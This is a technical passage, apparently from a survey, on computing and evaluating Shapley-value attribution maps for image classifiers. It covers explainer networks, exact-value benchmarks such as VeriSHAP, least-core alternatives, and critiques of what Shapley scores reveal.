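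The researchers tested the method on ImageNette with a vision transformer and 196 patches, using Kernel SHAP with a million samples as the reference. With only 512 samples per training image, the network's predictions were much more accurate than the estimates it was trained on. Its error was similar to that of Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. Permutation sampling also worked, but SGD-Shapley, an estimator with substantial bias, gave poor results.

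Both approaches then received the same total computation. Kernel SHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the new method used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. The network was more accurate than Kernel SHAP at every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. With equal computation, its accuracy was similar to that of a network trained with FastSHAP's loss.

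Training a network on existing noisy maps takes little compute and makes them less noisy, which is useful even for someone who wants to explain only a fixed collection of images. This approach also works with newer estimators, as long as their bias is small.

### Newer explainer networks

Recent work mostly tries to make explainers easier to reuse or more general. Training a separate explainer for every classifier takes a lot of computation, and *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tries to avoid this by transferring the ability to explain from one transformer to another. Task arithmetic takes the change in a network's weights from learning a task and adds it to another network's weights.

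*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) removes the need for a separate explainer. Its classifier, ViaSHAP, computes a score for each region and adds the scores up to make its prediction. On image models, these scores did better than those of FastSHAP explainers trained for the same classifiers. The test measured accuracy with the highest-scoring half of the regions kept or removed, not how close the scores were to exact Shapley values. Because ViaSHAP is itself the classifier, it can't explain one that has already been trained in the usual way. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) starts with an existing transformer and builds on ViT Shapley to make it output explanations of its own predictions.

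*FW-Shapley* (2025) trains explainers for weighted Shapley values, which allow some coalition sizes to count more than others. It was as fast as FastSHAP on small images, but its evaluation also lacks exact values.

*OperatorSHAP* trains one explainer on grids of several resolutions. This is possible because, in sufficiently smooth games, the Shapley values approach the Aumann–Shapley value as the grid becomes finer. The method explains neural operators, which are networks that transform whole functions. It would need further testing before anyone could rely on it for image classifiers.

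### A good average can hide a bad map

The theorem for ViT Shapley limits the average error over images like those in the training data. Suppose 99 images have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 1.01. The average is only 0.02, even though the last image's map is useless. An average of 0.02 does guarantee that at most one image in ten has an error of 0.2 or more, but users can't identify those images from the average.

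The theorem gives no guarantee for images from a different source, such as another hospital's X-ray machine. Retraining the classifier may also make the explainer outdated.

Sampling methods can also be inaccurate, but they run the classifier on masked versions of the image they explain, whereas an explainer network does not. Suppose a classifier normally recognises cats by their faces but recognises one photograph by a watermark. If the explainer rarely saw such cases in training, it may highlight the face as usual. The normalisation step would still give the scores the correct total, and repeated runs would produce identical maps.

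This is a serious weakness because people often want explanations for the images on which a classifier behaves strangely. Published tests provide little evidence about how explainers perform on such images. FastSHAP remained competitive on Imagenette when its explainer trained on only 10% of the data, and the 2024 method worked on images outside its training set. Both results show that explainers can handle new images of a familiar kind, but not whether they can handle unusual ones.

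### Finding and repairing bad predictions

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, use the explainer where it seems reliable and add sampling where it doesn't. They propose two ways to find doubtful cases:

- Train several explainers with different random seeds and measure how much their scores disagree.
- Train a second network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled estimate.

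For the most doubtful inputs, the program runs a sampling estimator and combines the results:

$$\hat\phi=\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{network}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampling}}$$

It uses a set of calibration examples to choose $\lambda$ separately for each level of uncertainty. For example, if the expected squared error is 0.02 for the network and 0.06 for an unbiased sampling estimate, the best $\lambda$ is 0.75. The combination then has an expected squared error of 0.015, lower than either alone.

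Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on two tabular datasets and two text classifiers, but not on images. For a model that detects toxic text, the explainer's mean squared error was 0.032 overall and 0.007 on the half of the inputs whose explanations the program rated most reliable. After they added sampling for 20% of the inputs in a set of restaurant reviews, the worst 4% of explanations ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10% had before.

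The sampling estimator for the text models used 12 random orders per input. The same number of orders for an image with 196 patches would take about 2,350 model runs. If a fifth of the images needed sampling, the average would be about 470 runs per image.

Both detectors can miss errors. Several explainers trained on the same images may all make the same mistake on the watermarked cat, and the second network may never have seen a similar failure. Unless $\lambda$ falls as the sample grows, the combination also keeps part of the explainer's error, no matter how many samples the program adds.

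Another remedy is to use the explainer's scores as the proxy for the game in Regression MSR, the method from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). The method's correction requires residuals from data the proxy was not fitted to, so an explainer trained on other images is suitable.

Suppose the explainer predicts 3, 5 and 0 for the cat, and the program corrects this prediction using one of the six partial coalitions, drawn at random. The estimate for the ears is correct on average, and its variance is 1.8, compared with 27.5 for MSR without a proxy. If the explainer predicts 0, 0 and 8 instead, the estimate is still correct on average, but its variance rises to 33. A bad prediction can therefore make the estimate noisier than using no proxy, though drawing more coalitions reduces the variance.

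This kind of correction doesn't improve Kernel SHAP, because subtracting the explainer's scores before the regression and adding them back afterwards gives the same coefficients. It doesn't improve permutation sampling either, so a user of either estimator has to combine the two results as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do.

Kernel SHAP can still provide an independent check on a single image. If the explainer gives a patch a score of 0.05 and a sufficiently large Kernel SHAP run gives it 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, the explainer's score is four standard errors away and probably wrong.

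## Checking estimators against exact values

Researchers use estimators because exact Shapley values take too much computation, but measuring an estimator's sampling error requires those exact values. Insertion and deletion tests can't replace them because they measure how well a map ranks the regions, not how close its numbers are to the exact ones. Researchers therefore test estimators on small images, on decision trees or against a very long sampling run. Each of these tests can make an estimator look better or worse than it would on an image with 196 patches.

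### Small images scored in full

An image with 16 regions has 65,536 coalitions, which a classifier can score in about a minute at 1,000 images a second. The image games in three 2026 studies (Rundel and colleagues, Fumagalli and colleagues, and *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*) all have 14 superpixels or 16 patches. None of them shows which estimator is best for the 196 patches of a standard vision transformer.

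A sample covers a far larger share of the coalitions in a small game than in a large one. At the largest budget of 8,192 runs, the estimators in Rundel and colleagues' study had sampled half of all coalitions for the 14 superpixels and an eighth for the 16 patches. This helps a consistent estimator, because its error must vanish as the sample approaches the full set. With 196 patches, even a million runs cover only about one coalition in $10^{53}$, so consistency doesn't help.

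Large regions also change the game. When a 224-by-224-pixel image is divided into 16 equal blocks, each block is 56 pixels wide and covers about 12 ordinary patches. The game no longer includes interactions between patches in the same block, so Shapley values may be easier or harder to estimate on a coarse grid than on a fine one.

Full scoring could handle somewhat more regions than it has so far. At the same speed, each image would take 17 minutes with 20 regions, about nine hours with a 5 by 5 grid, and more than two years with a 6 by 6 grid.

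### Tree models with known answers

Decision trees make much larger tests possible because their exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Unlike neural networks, however, trees limit how many features can interact. A leaf depends only on the features that the tree splits on along the path to it, so if no path uses more than six features, no interaction involves more than six.

An estimator that relies on this kind of simplicity can therefore do well on trees and badly on images. For example, the fractional factorial design did badly on the 16-patch vision transformer, but in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests on a table with 30 columns, its mean squared error was one-fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's.

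The number of players and the type of model are also hard to separate in these benchmarks. In the accuracy comparison by Rundel and colleagues, every game with 64 or more players explains a tree model, and every game with 20 or fewer explains a neural network. ShapleyOG ranked first in nearly every run on the five large games, but its average rank on the small ones fell as low as 3.4 out of seven. This could be because adaptive sampling helps more in large games, or because ShapleyOG's Gaussian process suits trees better than networks.

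Artificial games avoid this problem because their designer chooses the interactions and can compute exact Shapley values by splitting each one equally among the players involved. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* includes such games with 40, 80 and 160 players. Each game combines all single-player and pairwise effects with the effects of many randomly chosen groups of 3 to 40 players. The ranking of the two versions of EASE reversed as the games grew, so rankings from small games don't always hold for larger ones. But the random groups have no spatial structure, whereas the patches that interact in a photograph often belong to the same object.

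### Very long sampling runs

A long run works for any model and any number of regions, but it replaces the exact values with another estimate. If the reference run is unbiased and independent of the estimator under test, the two expected squared errors add up:

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}}\|^2=\mathbb E\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2+\mathbb E\|\phi_{\text{ref}}-\phi\|^2$$

An imprecise reference inflates the measured errors of the best estimators by the largest factor. Suppose one estimator has a squared error of 0.001, another has 0.010, and the reference also has 0.010. The measured errors are then 0.011 and 0.020, so a tenfold difference looks less than twofold.

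For a game in which 50 US states supply training data, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* estimated its reference values from 200,000 runs, 20 times the largest budget it tested (10,000). That is enough to rank estimators roughly, but it may hide differences between estimators that are much more efficient than the one used to compute the reference.

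The same approach seems feasible for 196 patches, with a million model runs per photograph as the reference. Covert and colleagues already used Kernel SHAP estimates of this length to check their explainer networks. If the $1/m$ rule holds, the reference would have about a hundredth of Kernel SHAP's squared error at 10,000 runs. An estimator with a third of Kernel SHAP's squared error at 10,000 runs would then appear to have 34% of it, which is accurate enough. At 1,000 images a second, computing references for 30 photographs would take a little over eight hours. The 2026 benchmarks discussed here did not include such a test.

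### How VeriSHAP bounds the exact values

Boetius and colleagues take a different approach with VeriSHAP, the program that found exact values for a handwritten digit with 64 regions. It uses methods from neural network verification, which tries to prove what a network can and cannot output over a range of inputs. VeriSHAP computes a lower and an upper limit for each Shapley value, with the exact value guaranteed to lie between them.

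To bound the value of one region, the program works as follows:

1. It puts all coalitions of the other regions into a single group, called a branch.
2. For each branch, it calculates limits on how much the region can add to any coalition in it.
3. It multiplies the limits by the branch's total Shapley weight and adds up the results.
4. It splits the branches that contribute most to the gap between the two totals. Each split chooses another region and separates the coalitions that show it from those that hide it.
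5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the totals meet or are close enough.

Suppose a branch has fixed $s$ regions, of which $r$ are visible and the rest hidden. Its weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom sr}$$

This follows from revealing the regions in a random order. The weight is the probability that the $r$ visible regions appear before the region being scored and the hidden ones after it. The scored region is equally likely to take any position among these $s+1$ regions, so exactly $r$ others come before it with probability $1/(s+1)$. Those $r$ are the visible regions with probability $1/\binom sr$. The undecided regions can appear anywhere, so they don't affect the weight, and the program never has to list the coalitions in a branch.

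In the cat example, the ears add 2 to the empty picture, 4 to the face, 1 to the background and 4 to both together. With only two other regions, the calculation is short:

| Splits so far | Branch | Weight | Ears add at least | Ears add at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All coalitions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Face | Face visible | 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| | Face hidden | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Face, then background | Face visible | 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
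| | Face hidden, background visible | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| | Both hidden | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The limits on the ears' Shapley value start at 1 and 4, narrow to 2.5 and 3 after the first split, and meet at 2.83 after the second. The branch with the visible face needs no second split, because the background makes no difference there. Splitting on the background first would have given wider limits of 1.5 and 4. VeriSHAP uses limits on the gradient to pick the region whose visibility could change the result fastest.

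### Limits on a network's output

The table uses the tightest limits, which a program usually can't find without scoring every coalition. VeriSHAP instead represents each undecided region by a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) and calculates the possible range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. If a neuron computes $2e+4f-3$ from the ears $e$ and the face $f$ and replaces negative results with zero, its output lies between 0 and 3. In a branch where the face is visible, $f$ is 1 and the range narrows to between 1 and 3.

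Simple ranges ignore how neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons both output $e$, their difference is always zero, but subtracting one range from the other gives anything from −1 to 1. VeriSHAP therefore uses a method that also tracks linear formulas, in which equal terms cancel. For a purely linear network, the limits meet before any split. For the many networks that consist of linear pieces, the limits meet once every branch lies within one piece.

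The linear method takes longer to compute limits than simple ranges do, but its limits can be much tighter. On a table of sonar measurements with 60 columns, Boetius and colleagues got within 1.13% of the network's output after 400 seconds with the linear method, but only within 28.77% with simple ranges. On smaller tables, simple ranges reached the exact values sooner.

### Results on images

For the handwritten digit, the program explained the score for "4" on a picture of a "2". Recognisable patterns appeared after 25 seconds, and the limits met after 34 seconds and 512 rounds of splitting. Each round made at most 4,096 splits, so there were at most about two million branches, each covering trillions of coalitions on average. In every branch, the limits met before the program had to go down to a single coalition. The black baseline probably helped by keeping the score constant over many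 coalitions.

Boetius and colleagues also tested two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels: a cat from CIFAR-10 and a "pass on the right" sign from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They divided each image into superpixels and used the average training image as the baseline. These networks were larger than the one for digits, so the researchers reduced the number of branches per round to 1,024 and allowed two hours per image. The results are maps of upper and lower limits, with paler colours where the limits are closer together.

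Both networks are small, with two convolutional layers each, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 68.7% of test images correctly. None of the experiments used a vision transformer.

### Results on tables

These are the median times for ten rows from each table, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute time limit. "Within 10%" means that, for every column, the midpoint between the lower and upper limits differs from the exact value by at most 10% of the network's output.

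| Dataset | Columns | shap library, exact | VeriSHAP within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
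| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

The shap library ran out of memory on tables with 22 or more columns, but a program that scored the coalitions in batches could avoid this. The Mushroom table has only about four million coalitions, and its network has eight hidden neurons, so scoring them all should be feasible. VeriSHAP's advantage is more convincing for the larger tables, where scoring every coalition is impractical.

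However, the limits there are too wide for many purposes. If the Sonar network's output were split equally among 60 columns, each would get 1.7%, so limits within 10% can't show how most columns rank. Even the 1.13% reached after 400 seconds in the separate test is two thirds of an equal share.

VeriSHAP failed to find tight limits for Hepatitis C (28 columns), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The Hepatitis C network has only two hidden layers of eight neurons, fewer than the Sonar network's two layers of 32, so neither the number of columns nor the size of the network explains the failures. They seem to depend on how irregular the network's responses are. For Mushroom, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of network parameters, up to 32,768 hidden neurons. Changing the activation function, which determines how a neuron responds to its input, had a larger effect in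 the small network. With tanh, a smooth curve without linear pieces, exact values took 670 seconds instead of 25.

A user can tell early whether a case is likely to be difficult. Across the tables, the width of the first limits predicted the number of branches needed to get within 10%, with a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales.

### What the exact values showed about estimators

Boetius and colleagues used their results to test Kernel SHAP and the tree-based version of Regression MSR on neural networks for the Mushroom, Credit default and Automobile datasets. They increased the sample size until the graphics card ran out of memory, repeated each calculation 100 times and recorded the largest error for any column. Neither estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy.

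The 100 repetitions of Kernel SHAP took 346, 123 and 351 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25, 133 and 316. Boetius and colleagues count all the repetitions because a single run doesn't show how much the estimates vary. But Mayer and Wüthrich's formula gives a standard error from one Kernel SHAP run, which took only a few seconds here. Sampling is therefore still faster when a small error is acceptable.

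In a separate test with average values as the baseline, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller games. The tree-based Regression MSR was much less predictable. Its performance relative to the other two changed from one dataset to the next, which earlier tests with tree models hadn't shown. The trees probably cause this variation, because a version of Regression MSR with an additive proxy performed almost exactly like Leverage SHAP. This is a reason for caution about Regression MSR's good results on images with 16 patches.

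Upper and lower limits on a Shapley value can expose errors in an estimate even when the exact value is unknown. If the value must lie between 0.02 and 0.08, an estimate of 0.10 is wrong by at least 0.02. Boetius and colleagues used this idea for Steel faults, measuring the distance from each estimate to the nearer limit. They call the result optimistic, but their formula also counts this distance for estimates between the limits, which might be exactly right. In this example, it would assign an error of 0.03 to an estimate of 0.05, although the minimum possible error is zero.

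## What an accurate Shapley value does and does not show

Even an exact Shapley value is an average, so a region with a positive value may lower the class score in the complete picture.

### Regions that help on average but hurt in the full image

Nagarajan and colleagues call such regions contextual distractors. Let $D$ be a region or group of regions and $C$ the rest of the image. For a chosen class, $D$ is a contextual distractor of strength $\gamma>0$ if

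$$v(N)-v(C)\le-\gamma$$

Adding $D$ to the otherwise complete image therefore lowers the score by at least $\gamma$. The definition does not constrain smaller coalitions, where adding $D$ may raise the score.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A coalition also gets a bonus of 60 if it contains all the useful players and neither distractor. The useful players are worth 100 together, but all six are worth only 50.

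Each distractor still has an exact Shapley value of 3. It always adds 5, but it destroys the bonus if it comes after all four useful players and before the other distractor. This happens in one out of 30 random orders, which lowers its average contribution by 2.

Nagarajan and colleagues created a distractor in real images by adding a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures, then training a ResNet-50 to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They divided each image into 64 patches and studied the cat logit on 100 marked cat pictures. When the other visible patches gave a low cat logit (the bottom 20% of coalitions), the marker raised it by 0.351 on average. When those patches gave a high cat logit (the top 20%), the marker lowered it by 0.373. This change of sign was expected because the researchers had selected pictures that showed it. But the marker patches still had a positive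 average Shapley score, 0.220, on the 74 pictures included in the comparison.

The second study used Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for features associated with each class. The researchers kept features that most human annotators considered separate from the main object. They also required that, on average, each region raise the class logit when the other visible patches gave a low logit and lower it when those patches gave a high one. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The screening did not test the complete image separately, so some of these regions may not meet the formal definition.

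In a photograph of a stove, the fire had a Shapley score of 3.60, but adding it to a partial image that already gave a high stove logit lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. In another photograph, a flag had a score of 3.76 for the class "flagpole", but adding it to a partial image lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05.

The fire's score is reasonable as an average, because the fire helps the network when little else is visible. The score doesn't mean the network needs the fire to recognise this stove. A user can test that by running the model once more on the complete photograph with only the fire hidden.

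### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core as a complement to Shapley values. It limits the worst case instead of averaging. If a coalition is worth more than the sum of its members' scores, the difference is its shortfall. The least core contains every set of scores $x_i$ that makes the largest shortfall, $\varepsilon$, as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }S$$

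This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it assumes that the empty coalition is worth zero. In the cat example, the ears and face are worth 8 together and the background is worth 1 alone, but the scores must add up to 8. The smallest $\varepsilon$ is therefore 0.5, and the background must receive exactly 0.5. The ears and face share the other 7.5, of which the ears can receive anything from 1.5 to 4.

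We need a second rule to choose among these answers. Minimising the sum of squared scores gives the ears and face 3.75 each. The nucleolus, which goes on to minimise the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, gives the ears 2.75 and the face 4.75. The Salient ImageNet study minimised the sum of squares, which can hide real differences between useful regions.

The least core limits the total score of a distractor because the constraint for the rest of the image, $C$, gives

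$$\sum_{i\in D}x_i\le v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon$$

In the six-player game, $\varepsilon$ is 30, so the two distractors can together receive at most $-50+30=-20$. Both rules give each distractor −10. Without a second rule, a solver returned 5 for one distractor and −25 for the other.

Computing the least core exactly, like computing exact Shapley values, requires the score of every coalition. With 64 patches, the linear program has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ constraints, and it can be slow to solve even when all the scores are available. For a game with 16 players, Kera and colleagues needed about 36 minutes to find the nucleolus in the runs that finished within an hour. Their smooth approximation took 5.4 seconds.

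Nagarajan and colleagues therefore estimated both quantities by sampling. In the marker experiment, they used 100 random orders per image for the Shapley values and 6,400 random coalitions for the least core. These are the average total scores for the regions in the Salient ImageNet study, with other regions that affect the prediction as controls:

| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher in |
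|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The least core gave distractors less credit than the Shapley value did, but their average score was still positive. A user who looked only for negative scores would miss many distractors with either method.

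Sampling may have weakened the least core here. In games with 10 or 14 players, Kera and colleagues measured how well each method ranked harmful players, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Exact Shapley values scored 0.79. The least core with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.00 using every coalition and 0.88 using a tenth of them. Its score for finding useful players fell only to 0.98. With 64 patches, 6,400 coalitions are far less than a tenth of the total.

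Another concern is that Nagarajan and colleagues gave each patch a 50% chance of being visible, so only about one coalition in a thousand showed more than 44 of the 64 patches. The sample almost certainly left out $C$, the coalition whose constraint the theoretical argument relies on. On ResNet-50, the marker patches had a Banzhaf value, which averages over coalitions similar in size to those sampled, of 0.076. This is close to their least-core score of 0.041, so much of the difference between the least-core score and the Shapley score of 0.220 may come from the sizes of the coalitions. This explanation doesn't work for ViT-B/16, where the Banzhaf score was 0.355 and the least-core score was −0.221.

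### Do the axioms fit the question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms don't make Shapley values a good general measure of importance. One of their arguments concerns redundant features. Suppose that either of two features, A and B, is enough for a score of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If a modeller adds C, an exact copy of B, and uses the conditional value function, all three features receive 1/3. A's value falls even though the model's output is the same for every real input. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore give different results.

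One response is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before effects. If B causes its copy C, then C receives nothing and the other scores stay the same. But this requires knowing the causal order, and neighbouring image patches usually have no obvious one. Anyone comparing two heat maps should at least use the same regions for both.

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom. Without it, the other axioms would not single out the Shapley value, because they would allow a rule that splits the total equally among all regions except dummies. In the cat example, that rule would give every region 2.67.

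Even with linearity, Shapley values can be uninformative when a model multiplies its inputs. If it multiplies two independent inputs that both average zero, inputs of 10 and 0.1 each receive half of the output. This equal split is defensible because doubling either input doubles the output, but it would mislead someone who expects the larger input to receive a larger score.

They also object that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A Shapley explanation compares the prediction with the baseline's score, which may not be the comparison the user wants. Changing the value function can solve this. To explain why a network prefers "cat" to "dog", a program can use the cat logit minus the dog logit. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, the resulting map is the cat map minus the dog map.

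The scores also don't show how to change the model's output. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x=1$, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input has a Shapley value of 2. Yet increasing or decreasing $x$ would lower the output. A user who wants to raise the output has to test specific changes to the input.

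### Irrelevant features with non-zero values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a stricter definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed from it.

One of their examples has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. The model returns the second input if the first is 1, and the third otherwise. For (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The first two inputs guarantee this result, so the third is irrelevant, but its exact Shapley value is 1/8.

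This value is positive because some coalitions leave out the switch. When all inputs are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1/2. Revealing that the third input is 1 raises the average to 3/4. The opposite problem occurs for the input (1, 1, 1), where the switch is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. The problem is therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof doesn't establish how often it happens in image networks.

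A defender of Shapley values can reply that the third input is not a dummy, because it changes the expected output in some coalitions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some of these coalitions should not count. Both positions are coherent, because a Shapley value with this value function measures how much a feature changes the expected output, while relevance concerns what guarantees the actual output.

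Someone who cares about guarantees can change the value function to give a coalition 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values then become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for (1, 1, 1). In general, revealing more features can't undo a guarantee, so no contribution is negative, and a feature receives zero only if adding it to a coalition never creates a guarantee.

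Relevance is hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for a restricted class of logical circuits. A fast method that always gave irrelevant features zero and relevant ones a non-zero value would therefore imply P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The requirement is also very strict for photographs, because a few visible patches would have to guarantee the class however the rest of the image was filled in, even if the filling was designed to fool the network.

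### Equal scores for networks that behave differently

A score of zero on a watermark does not by itself show that the network ignores it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for any score and any behaviour near the current input, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both.

An example with one input shows why. The input's Shapley value is the model's output at the current input minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose the current input is 0 and the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One model returns 0 everywhere. A second model also returns 0 at −1, 0 and 1, but its output rises steeply as the input passes through 0. The input has a Shapley value of 0 in both models, even though a small change to it would affect only the second model's output.

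Someone might use the scores to test whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. The theorem limits how well any such test can work:

$$\text{lowest detection rate}\le\text{highest false-alarm rate}$$

The left side is the lowest rate over networks that do respond, and the right side is the highest over networks that don't. If a test detects every responsive network at least 80% of the time, it must raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some unresponsive network. Raising an alarm at random 80% of the time, without using the scores, would do as well as such a test.

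This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more regular than the constructed ones. But the problem also appears on average in simple models. For one family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change in a quarter to half of cases.

The experiments used real datasets, with ten trained networks for each. The image tests covered ten pixels in each of 20 pictures and changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether a pixel mattered and which way to change it. On images, plain gradients and LIME did no better, so the result is not specific to Shapley values. Single pixels are also a hard test, and scores for patches might do better.

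The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs chosen to answer it. In the experiments, 20 altered copies were enough to measure the effect of one feature. A user who suspects that a model relies on a watermark could try 20 changes to that part of the image, which takes far fewer runs than computing a Shapley map of 196 patches. A map may still help the user find something to test.

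A feature ranking that is correct for one network may also be wrong for another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. The ranking must therefore change from model to model or leave the two features unranked. An exact map describes the network in use, and retraining that network could reverse the order of two correlated patches without changing its accuracy.

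### What one score per region leaves out

A single score per region can't show whether two regions provide the same information. In a task that Sumiyasu uses, the value of a set of numbers is the sum of its distinct members. The set 2, 2, 1 is worth 3, because the second 2 adds nothing. Each of the three numbers has an exact Shapley value of 1, so the scores don't show that a 2 and the 1 are worth more together (3) than the two 2s (2).

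*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* therefore builds a group directly. Its method, called MoXI, starts with a hidden image and repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the class probability most, given the patches already visible:

$$b_k=\arg\max_{b\notin S_{k-1}}v\bigl(S_{k-1}\cup\{b\}\bigr)$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ contains the patches chosen so far. A patch that repeats information from those patches adds little, so the method skips it. Choosing the first 8 of 196 patches takes 1,540 model runs, and ordering all of them takes 19,306.

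This method did much better than Shapley values in the earlier test with 4% of the patches (about 8) visible. But the Shapley values were estimated from only 200 samples, so sampling error may explain part of the difference. The test also measures what the method directly maximises.

Choosing patches to remove requires a separate search from choosing patches to insert, and can give a different group. Hiding the 10% of patches chosen by this method reduced accuracy to 16%, while hiding those chosen by Grad-CAM left it at about 79%. The groups chosen for insertion often included background as well as the object, while those chosen for deletion concentrated on the object. Patches that are enough for a prediction are therefore not always the ones whose removal would change it.

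Choosing one patch at a time can miss patches that help only in combination. TRACE, a method in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, searches for a whole group of fixed size. It tries many random groups, keeps those with the highest scores, then favours the regions that appear in them. In tests on hallucinated answers from two vision-language models, a single mask found this way repaired 94.44% and 96.00% of cases. The search returns the best group it tested, which may not be the best possible. A high-scoring group may also include an odd combination of patches to which the model responds too strongly.

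Shapley values can also be adjusted to select a less redundant set of players. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* gives an example in which three players jointly create two units of value and two others jointly create one. The first three each have a Shapley value of 0.67 and the other two each have 0.5, so picking the top three would leave out the second group. The proposed method lowers the scores of related players after each choice and selects two players from the first group and one from the second.

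### What people conclude from the scores

Accurate scores help only if people interpret them correctly. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and others (2020) in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment and trusted it too much. Weerts and others (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether a prediction was correct.

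People may also accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked strange, a data scientist told them that such models use complicated mathematics and may find things people don't understand. The managers could therefore take both expected and unexpected results as signs that the model worked. Similarly, a heat map that highlights a cat's face could persuade people because they expect the face to matter, even if the network also relies on a marker.

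More information about a model doesn't necessarily help people find its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2018) let participants see how a simple model with few features worked. The participants became better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to process. The study did not use Shapley maps, so its result may not apply to them.

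Researchers could test Shapley maps directly by using networks with a known fault, such as the red marker, and counting how many people find the fault with a Shapley map, with a simpler map and with no map.
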